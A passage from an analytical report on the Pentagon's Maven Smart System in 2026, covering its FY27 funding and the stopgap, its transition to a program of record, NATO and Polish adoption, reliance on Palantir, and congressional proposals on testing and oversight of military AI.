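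By August, three of the four committees that handle the defense budget had finished their versions, according to *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026). The Senate's appropriations bill came last, and its draft text, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense for the fiscal year ending* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), is dated 15 November, more than six weeks into the fiscal year.

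The Senate bill has nearly the same total as the House version. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $25 million less than the President requested for the accounts in the bill, but adds almost $92 billion for priorities such as munitions, drones, missile defense and shipbuilding. The committee must therefore have cut about $92 billion from other parts of the request, or more than 8 percent of the bill.

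The priorities it names do not include command software. The MSS line is an obvious place to look for savings because it has just grown sevenfold, and the committee could cut it in half and still more than triple the 2026 amount. But the totals in the two bills do not show what either committee did to the line, so it is uncertain how much of the $2.1 billion each would provide.

The committee's general views on budgeting partly support the MSS request. The committee criticizes the administration for moving core programs into one-time mandatory money and argues that progress depends on "steady, predictable, and consistent funding increases". The department requested regular money for MSS and attached a five-year plan, as the committee prefers. But the committee also wants the services to avoid large swings in their requests from year to year, and the increase from 2026 to 2027 is very large.

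The outlook is worse for the AI Arsenal. Senator Mitch McConnell, who is in charge of the Senate bill, said it was "safe to conclude" there would be no third reconciliation bill, according to Defense Daily. Another senior Republican on the committee also opposes one. The Senate bill moves nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into regular funding, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. The summary lists $40.6 billion for long-term munitions contracts and $9.4 billion for Golden Dome, the planned national missile defense system. If all of that came out of the $69 billion, at most $19 billion would be left for everything else, less than half of what the department wants for AI computing.

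The defense authorization bill is moving through Congress separately. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version supports $1.15 trillion for national defense. For a selection of weapon systems, the House proposed authorizing $1.7 billion more than the department's regular request, while the Senate committee proposed the amount requested, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). That selection covers weapons such as helicopters, not command software. Neither the comparison nor the overall total shows whether either version has a provision on Maven, which could set conditions on the program or require reports about it.

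### The stopgap to 11 December

President Trump signed a continuing resolution on 2 September. It funds agencies at 2026 levels through 11 December and prevents the department from starting new production, according to Smith (2026) in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*.

The stopgap covers 72 days of the new fiscal year. A rough estimate of its effect on MSS assumes that money for Mission Command Applications arrives at an even daily rate. Over those 72 days, $240 million a year would yield about $47 million, while the requested $2 billion a year would yield about $395 million. The program would have about $350 million less to spend by 11 December than if Congress had passed the full request on time.

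This is only an illustration, and the program's actual budget may differ. Stopgap laws often include exceptions that let particular programs spend faster, and an exception for MSS would make the $47 million too low. Smith mentions extensions for a government technology fund and for the sharing of cybersecurity information, but neither concerns MSS.

Money from earlier laws can also reduce the stopgap's effect. Officials can still use any leftover 2026 research money, which remains available through September 2027. The line may also have some of its $275 million in reconciliation money left. Similarly, Golden Dome's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said in November that the program was moving ahead during the stopgap with 2026 reconciliation money it had already obligated, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

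The Senate committee points out that a stopgap continues only annual appropriations, so it does not extend the reconciliation money. The JADC2 line had $569 million from both sources in 2026, and the stopgap renews only the $294 million from the annual act. Once the reconciliation money runs out, the line would have about half of its 2026 budget. The reconciliation money may last a while, since the committee found that the department had obligated only half of all its money from the 2025 law almost a year after it passed.

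Officials have little freedom to fill a funding gap with money from elsewhere in the budget. They can normally move no more than $15 million into a research budget line without prior approval from Congress. That would cover less than three days of spending at the requested rate of $2.1 billion a year, or about 19 days at the 2026 rate.

Headquarters that already use MSS should be able to keep using it, but a command expecting thousands of new licenses in October would probably have to wait. If the Virtual Joint Operations Center had no funding in 2026, it would count as a new start, which a stopgap generally bars.

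A ten-week delay would not necessarily cost the program money. If Congress passed the full $2.1 billion in December, the department would have until September 2028 to obligate it. But the program office would have to sign contracts, connect networks and train users in fewer months than planned, or postpone part of the expansion to the following year.

A full-year stopgap would do far more damage. The Senate committee notes that the US military operated under one for the first time in fiscal 2025. If that happened again in 2027, the JADC2 line would get about $294 million in regular money, or 14 percent of the request. MSS could still be a program of record, but its budget would be close to what it was before Feinberg's order.

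On 19 November, four days after the date on the Senate committee's draft, the department was still funded by the stopgap. The two chambers had not agreed on a final bill, or on the amount for the budget line that includes MSS. Without an agreement by 11 December, they would need to pass another stopgap to keep the department funded.

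## April to December 2026: carrying out the order

The stopgap law held back new money for MSS, but officials did not need a 2027 appropriation to move staff, contracts and security approvals between offices. Feinberg had told them to finish by 30 September 2026. The Department of Defense does not appear to have announced by early December that MSS had become a program of record, and it would no longer confirm who was running the program. Use of the software still kept growing among US forces and allies.

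### A program director and an unsettled program

By early August the department had appointed Army Colonel Molly Solsbury as MSS program director within the CDAO, DefenseScoop reported. She had commanded a military intelligence brigade, served in special operations units, including Delta Force, and worked as a director on Project Ridgway, the 18th Airborne Corps's effort to adopt AI. That corps runs the Scarlet Dragon exercises, so she had probably seen MSS from the user's side.

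Her appointment suggests that the CDAO had taken over management of MSS from the NGA, as the memo required, but not that officials had finished moving the contracts and security approvals.

Solsbury's official biography described her job as helping the CDAO to act as a "service-level experimentation support organization" and to extend the platform across the forces. That work consists mostly of spreading the software, whereas a program manager, as DAU defines the role, is also responsible for its cost, schedule and performance. Solsbury may have had that responsibility too, since a biography may not list all of her duties.

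Anonymous sources told DefenseScoop that she was also steering work related to the proposed Enterprise Command and Control Program Office. Feinberg's memo had chosen MSS as the program of record over the combined platform planned for that office, but the larger plan had evidently not been dropped five months later. A Pentagon official also suggested this in August, telling DefenseScoop that the department was still evaluating its options.

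Eight weeks before the deadline, officials were apparently still discussing what the program should include. If they choose the combined platform, MSS could become part of a program of record rather than a program of record itself.

DefenseScoop's sources also cautioned that the department had disclosed very little about moving MSS beyond "fragmented deployments". The Pentagon official did not say whether every combatant command could use the newest functions, so a command counted as a user may have had older tools than Central Command had during the war.

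### Uses beyond targeting

In a demonstration that DefenseScoop (2026) described in April, Cameron Stanley, the CDAO's head, called MSS a product "that we are deploying across the entire department". Much of that expansion had little to do with targeting. At a Washington conference in September, he said the department was adding data on logistics, readiness, supply chains and budgets, and working on modeling and simulation, according to Defense One.

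The war with Iran had given the department a practical reason to do this. Stanley said the war had revealed the need for a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions inventory. If US forces kept up the campaign's later pace of about 320 targets a day and used roughly one munition per target, they would need about 30,000 munitions for 90 days, more than twice as many as they used in the whole campaign. A commander can see on a targeting map which missile is in range, but also needs current stock figures from the services' logistics systems to know whether firing it will leave enough for next month.

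Stanley said MSS had already replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems. His loose estimate is close to the "eight or nine" he gave in his earlier demonstration, and Defense One's report names none of the systems. Staff may have stopped using some that the department still pays for, and the department saves money only when it shuts them down.

He described security approval as a bottleneck that is "really really hard to get around". The process, from announcing a need to getting permission to run the software on a military network, can take 18 months. This gives offices a reason to build new tools inside MSS, since a tool on an approved platform will probably need less review than a separate system.

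The Marine Corps shows how an administrative tool can bring in users. By June, an app in MSS had replaced its manual procedure for situation reports, which units use to tell their headquarters about their condition and activities. About 5,500 marines used the software in the month before a training summit in late August, according to Terrill. That is about 3 percent of the roughly 170,000 marines on active duty, and some of these users may only have filed reports.

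On 1 October a new license opened MSS to every Marine command and organization, including the reserves, on any network a marine has permission to use. The Marine Corps had said its August 2025 license gave all marines access, but Terrill reports that it covered only specific commands and worked only on SIPRNet, the military's network for secret information.

The new license began on 1 October, the first day of the fiscal year, so the stopgap law did not prevent every expansion. The Marine Corps may have paid for it from its own operating budget or with money left over from fiscal 2026. The license also began the day after Feinberg's deadline for moving all MSS contracts to the Army's enterprise agreement with Palantir, so it could be an early order under that agreement, though many annual contracts start on that day.

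Marines got access to MSS before they got a full plan for using it. The Marine Corps put training materials on a secure website and encouraged each command to name someone to lead its adoption of the system, but said in October that it would publish an implementation plan separately.

The Army's training plans were more detailed, though they date from the day after Feinberg signed the memo. Stenson describes an eight-hour practical course for soldiers who will operate the system. The Command and General Staff College planned to add MSS to its core curriculum for mid-career officers, so that graduates would already know the software their next unit was using. The Army was also developing a course for people who want to build their own tools with little or no programming. Eight hours is enough to learn the main controls, but probably not enough to learn to recognize when an algorithm is failing,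 a skill soldiers learned in the Scarlet Dragon exercises.

The Army intended to merge these efforts into a single training plan as it moved to designate Maven "a system of record". That term normally means the authoritative source for a certain kind of data and does not refer to budgets. Its use in Stenson's article may be a mistake for "program of record".

The course for builders would have plenty of potential students. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told investors in November that Maven had more than 100,000 users and a community of 25,000 builders, according to a transcript from Forecaster. That share is surprisingly high, so the count may include anyone who has made even a simple form. Sankar also said that 46 teams had just taken part in a Maven hackathon. An Army team won with a planning and simulation tool for protecting forces, and another came second with a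 tool for analyzing drone incursions.

He said demand was also growing among small units on land and at sea that lack a reliable connection. Palantir has a small computer for them, called DORA, that runs Maven's functions offline. According to Sankar, soldiers can use it to connect older sensors and weapons within hours, without help from engineers. DORA could remove one of the main limits on MSS, its dependence on cloud computing. However, a unit working offline won't receive new data from elsewhere until it reconnects, so its map may be out of date.

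### Whether officials met the September deadline

Whether MSS is now a program of record depends partly on which of DAU's two definitions one uses. The first requires a place in the five-year plan. MSS arguably met it in April 2026, when the 2027 budget request went to Congress with money planned through 2031 for Mission Command Applications, but the public budget tables still do not give MSS its own line.

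The other definition requires program initiation, and no public record of that step for MSS appears to exist.

6ix's *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) dates the call on which Sankar spoke to 2 November, 33 days after the deadline. Sankar said Maven was now available to all the services, and Ryan Taylor, the chief revenue officer, described it as the foundation of the company's US government business, which had grown 96 percent in a year. The call was an obvious opportunity to announce Maven's program-of-record status, but nobody mentioned it, according to Forecaster's transcript.

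The executives promoted the company's other successes, so the omission is some evidence that they had nothing to announce. The evidence is weak because they spent most of the call on commercial customers and may have thought investors had already heard the news in March.

Three weeks later, on 24 November, DefenseScoop still reported that leaders had directed the change and did not describe it as finished. The department could also have changed the date without telling anyone, since Feinberg had let Emil Michael's office adjust the timetable to avoid disrupting users.

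Officials most likely completed some of the transfers and left the formal decision for later. In August they were still weighing different forms for the program, and a quick decision would have left them only a few weeks for the paperwork. It is possible but less likely that they finished on time and kept quiet. The department has often refused to discuss MSS on security grounds, but confirming a change of budget status would give an enemy very little, and the change would have been an easy success to report.

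### The Super Intelligence Office

In September President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their correspondence, reports, websites and job titles. In November the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office (SIO). Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the order does not alter existing AI regulations. The new term does not describe a technical advance either. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that exceed human intelligence, and the renaming did not change MSS.

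Stanley, who still leads the office, said its programs would continue "uninterrupted under the new banner". Earlier versions of the office's website named other officials and positions, but by late November the leadership page listed only Stanley and his principal deputy, Andy Mapes.

An anonymous source told Vincent that Solsbury was no longer the MSS program director and suggested that several other senior posts in the office were vacant. Pentagon spokespeople would not say who held the job or confirm what Solsbury was now doing. The claim rests on one person, but the department could easily have corrected it. If it is true, Solsbury left less than four months after reporters learned of her appointment, while her office was supposed to be completing the transition.

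Savan Kong, a former chief experience officer at the department, told Vincent that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail". Feinberg had promised clear accountability as one of the benefits of the new status. A company that wants to connect its software to the platform, or a soldier reporting a fault from outside the usual channels, can no longer look up who runs the program, though commanders can presumably still find out internally whom to call when MSS fails.

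### NATO and Poland

NATO published more about its own version's progress than the Pentagon did about MSS. Maven Smart System NATO reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), which reprints an account from the alliance's military headquarters. Four days later, NATO's communications agency confirmed in a letter that the system met all the requirements of Allied Command Operations. NATO's security board separately approved it for the alliance's classified network. Colonel Arnel David, the American director of NATO's Maven task force, said this allowed NATO to use it "for everything, including exercises, missions, and activities".

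The word "technical" matters because the software met its requirements before every headquarters had it. NATO said the milestone opened the way to further use across Allied Command Operations' subordinate headquarters. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* omits the word, which makes the rollout sound more complete than it was.

NATO's users built and deployed more than 50 applications during 2025, according to David. In the exercise Steadfast Deterrence, which ended in May 2026, staff used the system to automate parts of the script and the imaginary enemy's responses. The exercise was a useful test of the software, but much less demanding than a war.

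NATO keeps its data on its own servers, and its version of Maven can work with any AI model, including those from the French company Mistral and the American company Meta. The Pentagon did not have this flexibility when it had to replace Claude.

Poland signed its contract on 27 November 2026. Warsaw Business Journal's *Ministry of Defense happy with purchase of AI from Palantir* (2026) gives the value as $300 million over five years. At $60 million a year, that is more than a third of what the Pentagon was paying annually under the first order on its main MSS contract. The Polish version will be called Saturn, according to Jones's *Poland strikes deal with US tech firm for military AI tool* (2026).

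Defense Minister Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz compared the contract's importance to that of Poland's purchases of F-35 fighters and Apache helicopters. NCZAS.INFO's *Kontrowersyjny ruch resortu Kosiniaka-Kamysza* (2026) reported that he said the General Staff, the operational, cyber and territorial defense commands, and the logistics inspectorate would benefit. He also considered the terms much better than those of a comparable British deal, though the two deals may cover different services and numbers of users.

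Some Poles had worried about giving an American company access to military data. The ministry replied, in its statement in *Poland Purchases Palantir’s Maven Software*, that the software would run on the armed forces' closed infrastructure and that Palantir would have no access to the data or encryption keys and no outside access to the system. This protects the data but may slow repairs, because Palantir's engineers will have to deliver updates without a remote connection.

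Neither buyer seems to have cited Feinberg's order. NATO bought its version in the first half of 2025, well before he signed the order, and the alliance's account of the June milestone does not mention it. Poland's talks with Palantir date back to 2023, and Polish officials mainly cited the war in Ukraine. Kosiniak-Kamysz said that Ukraine could not have survived without Maven, which is hard to prove because Ukraine received many other kinds of help.

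Compatibility with NATO's systems was another key criterion for the ministry, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Polskie wojsko kupuje amerykański system. MON zdecydował* (2026). General Wiesław Kukuła, chief of the General Staff, said the software would bring Poland closer to NATO and strengthen its position in the alliance. He added that distance and time matter especially to a country on NATO's eastern flank.

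The ministry also called MSS the most "operationally proven" choice, so American use of the software in war may have influenced Poland. The software's status in the Pentagon's budget is a separate matter, but it could affect Poland later. Poland's contract runs until late 2031, about as far ahead as the Pentagon's current five-year plan, and Palantir will have more reason to keep improving the software if its largest military customer is still paying for it.

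## Reliance on Palantir and the question of oversight

Poland's defense ministry has said that Palantir will have no access to its military data or encryption keys. The Pentagon has said much less about who controls what in MSS. At least one news report has called the system government-owned. But DefenseScoop reported that Cameron Stanley, who runs the office responsible for MSS, called it "Palantir's software-as-a-service product" in his March demonstration. Under that model, a customer pays to use software that the supplier owns and maintains.

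### What the Pentagon owns and what it rents

Stanley's description fits the underlying platform, but other parts of MSS have other owners. The table separates the parts by owner as far as possible from the contracts and official statements.

| Part of MSS | Who supplies it | Who probably controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The armed services and intelligence agencies | The government |
| Applications | Palantir, other companies and military users | Varies by contract |
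| Computer-vision models | The NGA and its contractors | Varies by contract |
| Language models | Companies such as OpenAI and xAI | Their makers, except for open models |
| Underlying platform | Palantir | Palantir |

GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) explains that the department's "data rights" determine how it can use and distribute a contractor's intellectual property, and that it needs these rights to maintain its weapons. When the government pays to develop software, it can usually obtain "unlimited rights", which let it change the code and give it to anyone. It may instead get "government purpose rights", which let it share the code with other contractors for government work. When it buys commercial software, it normally gets only the rights in the seller's license.

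The Pentagon seems to have bought MSS as a commercial product. Poulson (2023) reported in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* that in May 2023 it published a redacted notice justifying a noncompetitive $13 million purchase of Palantir's proprietary software for MSS. Later purchases were also for licenses, including what the U.S. Marine Corps called an "enterprise Marine Corps license". No public contract record appears to give the department the platform's source code.

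The government has a much stronger claim to the data than to the software. War on the Rocks calls the department's insistence on exclusively owning its data "both reasonable and necessary", but its claims to commercial intellectual property more controversial. The CDAO's $33 million agreement in 2024 set up a data environment that the government owns and Palantir operates, which may be why some people think the government owns MSS.

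The department owns the data but may have trouble moving it to another company's system. It could copy its radar tracks and satellite images, but Palantir's data model holds the links that identify a track and an image as the same truck. If the department can export those links in a documented format, a competitor can reuse them. Otherwise the competitor would have to redo part of the integration work that Stanley said took seven years.

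Applications raise a similar problem. A marine can build a reporting tool in MSS without programming by assembling Palantir's components. The Marine Corps might own the design but still be unable to run the tool outside MSS.

Models are easier to replace, as the switch from Claude showed, but the department may also want to modify the ones it has. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* argues that the department needs intellectual property rights to modify military AI systems, partly to ensure that new training data does not make a model worse. If the NGA's computer-vision models started missing a new type of vehicle, the agency's contracts would determine whether it could retrain them itself or hire another company to do so.

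Stanley thinks renting is the better arrangement. In September he described his approach as "I'll pay a license for that, so you don't have to worry about development", and said the department could keep improving the software during the license period, Defense One reported. He acknowledged that the department used to be "standoffish" about buying software this way. Many officials have believed that owning a system helps avoid dependence on its vendor, according to War on the Rocks. Renting gave commanders working software quickly and left the development risk with Palantir. The main drawback would come later, if the price rose or a better product appeared and the department could not easily leave Palantir.

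### The argument that the Pentagon is locked in

A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the most important question was whether Palantir would try to make MSS "the platform of platforms" for command and control. "That would lock them in for a decade," the official said. The Pentagon declined to say whether MSS would become the centerpiece of its CJADC2 work. The Army already has an enterprise agreement with Palantir that could run for nearly another decade, until 2035.

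The purchasing history supports the official's concern. Palantir competed for the original pilot, but by 2023 the Pentagon was certifying it as the only suitable supplier. The Army solicited a single bid in 2024 and awarded the enterprise agreement without competition in 2025. Each purchase made the next easier to justify, because no other company had comparable experience with the department's classified data and users. Without that experience, a competitor might be unable to prove that its software was better.

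Retraining users would probably be one of the smaller burdens of switching to another system. The Army's basic course for MSS operators takes eight hours. Giving a similar course on a new system to the roughly 100,000 MSS users that Harper reported would take 800,000 hours in total, or about 400 working years, but only one working day per person.

The rest would be harder to replace. A new supplier would have to reconnect the data sources, rebuild the applications and obtain security approval on each network, and commands would need both systems until the new one worked. By Stanley's count, MSS has also replaced six to ten older systems, so some headquarters may have no older system to return to. Even replacing Claude, a single component of MSS, took roughly four months.

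These costs give Palantir leverage over the price. Suppose, using invented figures, that MSS licenses cost $1.5 billion a year, a competitor offers an equally good system for $1.2 billion, and the department has to pay for both during a two-year changeover. The overlap would cost an extra $2.4 billion, and the department would need another eight years to recover it by saving $300 million a year. Palantir could therefore charge 25 percent more than its competitor and still be the cheaper choice for officials who plan five years ahead. Any buyer that has to run two systems at once faces the same problem.

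### How well the replies hold up

Supporters of the arrangement can point to other companies' work on MSS. DefenseScoop reported that the department's 2027 budget request includes money for outside vendors to "develop and field applications on MSS". In a March 2026 blog post summarized by CSIS, Palantir described how an outside AI system could send its detections into MSS, where Palantir's AI agents could analyze them. In another example, detections from drone sensors entered the platform the same way.

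This reply is convincing for applications and models. If another company makes a better planning tool, the department can add it without asking Palantir to write one. The reply is much weaker for the platform itself, since the budget text provides for applications "on MSS" and the published descriptions mostly cover bringing outside data and tools into it. An open interface reduces dependence only if the department can also take its data, links and workflows out. In addition, about three-quarters of the request would expand access to MSS, leaving at most about a quarter to pay outside vendors.

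The Army's separate command-and-control awards of October 2026 are a better test, because a service that buys such software outside the MSS contracts keeps some alternatives open. How much they reduce the Army's reliance on Palantir depends on who built the software and whether it works without MSS. A system that can pass an order from a brigade to an artillery unit by itself would give the Army a fallback, but if it needs Palantir's map or data model, it would be one more system that depends on the platform.

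Supporters also argue that the enterprise agreement lowers prices by providing volume discounts and removing resellers' fees. It probably does, compared with what the Army would have paid for the same Palantir products under dozens of contracts. But a discount from Palantir's own list price does not show what a competitor would have charged. The department would have a stronger bargaining position if it could credibly threaten to stop using Palantir's products.

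The last reply is that users chose MSS. Probasco told DefenseScoop that Maven is growing "because people like it", and the Marine Corps bought its license after marines in the field asked for the software. This enthusiasm is good evidence that MSS is better than the whiteboards, email and separate terminals it replaced, but weaker evidence that it is better than a modern competitor. Few users have had a chance to try one, and most don't see what MSS costs.

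The department depends heavily on Palantir for the platform, but much less for the models and applications that run on it. This dependence predates Feinberg's order and was already considerable when troops were using MSS in Iran. A place in the five-year plan is likely to deepen it, because more headquarters can safely give up their older systems, but it also gives the department a single program office that could negotiate for export rights and fixed renewal prices. That office would have the most leverage before it signs the large orders planned for 2027.

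### Palantir's political ties

Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a former Marine officer, told DefenseScoop that people should examine "the ties these tech barons hold to the Trump administration" when considering how the department makes these decisions. She said Palantir's chairman, Peter Thiel, is "incredibly close to the vice president".

Palantir's spokesperson told DefenseScoop only that the company was proud of its military work, and referred questions about Maven to the Pentagon. A Pentagon official said the department would keep deploying AI rapidly through "strong industry partnerships". Neither published reply addressed Thiel or the vice president.

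Burger offered no evidence that the ties influenced Feinberg's order, which she said she had expected because of the earlier contract increases and deployments. Palantir's history with Maven is also a more ordinary explanation for the order. The company had worked on Maven for years and won its first large production contract in May 2024, under President Biden. Manson told DefenseScoop that the order continued "things that were already happening", although the second Trump administration wanted to move much faster.

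That history makes it unlikely that political ties explain why the Pentagon uses MSS. It is weaker evidence on whether those ties affected the terms, such as the decision to award the enterprise agreement without competition. An open competition, or a detailed public explanation of why competition was impossible, would have addressed much of the suspicion.

### Who will test the software

Probasco called MSS a "great potential tool" that comes with "some really gnarly questions", and thought Congress would want more oversight of it. Oversight is difficult partly because CJADC2 lacks concrete goals, which GAO criticized in April 2025. Without them, Congress can count licenses and users but cannot easily judge whether spending $2 billion a year is improving command and control. The lack of goals may also increase the department's reliance on Palantir. If officials do not specify what command-and-control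 software must do, companies will tend to build for whatever MSS already does.

Feinberg promised "rigorous testing and evaluation standards", but the department has been shrinking the offices best placed to apply them. The most important is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to judge, independently of the program offices, whether systems work in realistic conditions. Hegseth halved its staff, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of a March 2026 report by the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute. The department's 2027 request would cut the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), though Congress could still reject that cut.

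The Brennan Center also reported that Hegseth had closed the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which was meant to help commands prevent civilian harm and learn from it. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) notes that the department's civilian-harm policies formally remain in force, but their resources have fallen drastically since early 2025. Those policies describe much of the work that could have caught the outdated record in Minab, such as checking who lives and works around a target.

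Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy treats testing requirements as potential "blockers" that a new Barrier Removal Board can waive, Tom's Hardware reported. If a test held up an MSS update, the program office could presumably ask the board to waive the test.

The program office can still run its own tests of MSS, and Palantir and the model makers have every reason to find faults that would annoy users. But a program office under pressure to add users has an incentive not to report that its software is not ready, and a company is unlikely to publish its own failures. The case for an independent tester is especially strong because the published accuracy figures for Maven's computer vision are two years old.

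### Secrecy and its limits

The Pentagon has usually answered questions about MSS by citing operational security, the practice of withholding details that could help an enemy. DefenseScoop reported that experts have increasingly warned that the department overuses the term in ways that limit public accountability. The former senior official thought the silence also hurt the department, because people who hear nothing about responsible uses of AI assume that autonomous weapons are already choosing whom to kill.

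The department has been more open when it suited its purposes. In June 2026 its chief digital and AI officer gave a sworn declaration in a lawsuit against xAI, the maker of Grok. According to Just Security, he stated that a government version of Grok had contributed to MSS workflows used to deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours" in Iran. The department has usually given reporters less detail about a language model's part in the strikes. His statement is also hard to reconcile with CSIS's account, in which Anthropic alone supplied the language models in MSS at the time.

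The Pentagon has good reason to keep some details of MSS secret, such as the networks it runs on and the conditions in which its models fail. It is harder to justify withholding the program director's name, which Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm in November. A former military official told Vincent that, given how interwoven Maven is with military networks, "transparency is a must". The department could also publish its rights to export data from MSS, the name of any independent tester and the number of serious failures each year without telling an enemy how to defeat the system.

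Congress relies less on public statements because its defense committees can request classified briefings and withhold money until they get answers. This can be effective oversight, but outsiders cannot tell whether the committees are asking about software rights and error rates or mainly about how quickly the Pentagon can expand the system.

### The AI Guardrails Act and the defense bill

Eight days after Feinberg signed his memo, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced a bill to prohibit three military uses of AI. The U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) would bar the department from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, or to monitor or target people in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis". It would also bar lethal force by autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision".

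The secretary of defense could personally waive the last prohibition for a particular system for up to a year at a time. He would first have to certify that extraordinary national security circumstances required the waiver and that the system was no more likely than trained human operators to produce a result the commander did not intend. The bill is therefore weaker than its description by Senator Slotkin's office, which says it ensures that humans authorize when and how such weapons fire.

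The department says a person approves each target when it uses MSS, so the bill would have little direct effect on that use. Just Security points out that software that helps people choose targets falls outside the prohibitions. The surveillance rule might matter more, because Northern Command, which defends North America, uses MSS, and the rule applies "regardless of the origin of the data used". If the command loaded commercial location data on Americans into the platform, it would need a specific legal reason before using AI to track anyone in that data.

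The act has not advanced as a separate bill. The tracker Modern Action lists its latest action as its referral to the Senate Armed Services Committee on the day Slotkin introduced it. But she told NOTUS, for its article *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, that she expected the committee to include the act's contents in the 2027 defense authorization bill. The committee largely did so in the draft it finished on 10 June. According to Just Security, the Senate bill contains the same three prohibitions but not the waiver.

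Other parts of the authorization bill would affect MSS more. Much of the Senate's AI text comes from a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and it covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. The department would have to test such systems in realistic conditions, train operators to question and override them, and record failures and near misses in a central repository. According to the Arms Control Association, systems would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Senate text would give much of the testing to the operational test office, whose budget the department wants to cut by two-thirds.

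The House version is less prescriptive, but one section would require a new policy for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force, a description that fits software like MSS almost exactly. The policy would include rules on testing, human responsibility and keeping records that investigators can audit.

Neither approach limits how quickly forces can strike. An officer could approve hundreds of recommendations in an afternoon and still satisfy a rule that a human must decide. Just Security notes that the Senate proposals do not specify how much time or information a person needs to review a target properly, and that none systematically requires an assessment of how an AI system might affect civilians before forces use it.

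The 2026 authorization act classifies targeting and launch authorization as "inherently governmental" functions, according to Tom's Hardware. A Palantir engineer may therefore help a headquarters run MSS but cannot authorize a strike.

Senators have also proposed closer oversight of the companies whose models the department uses. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) described an October bill that would create new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. Because the bill is aimed at commercial frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, it might apply more directly to OpenAI and xAI than to Palantir, which mostly connects other companies' models to its platform.

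On 22 October, while the 2027 authorization bill was still unfinished, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include strong safeguards in it. The House and Senate usually vote on a compromise version in December or January. Their negotiators could keep the Senate's detailed rules, choose the House's shorter ones or drop parts of both.
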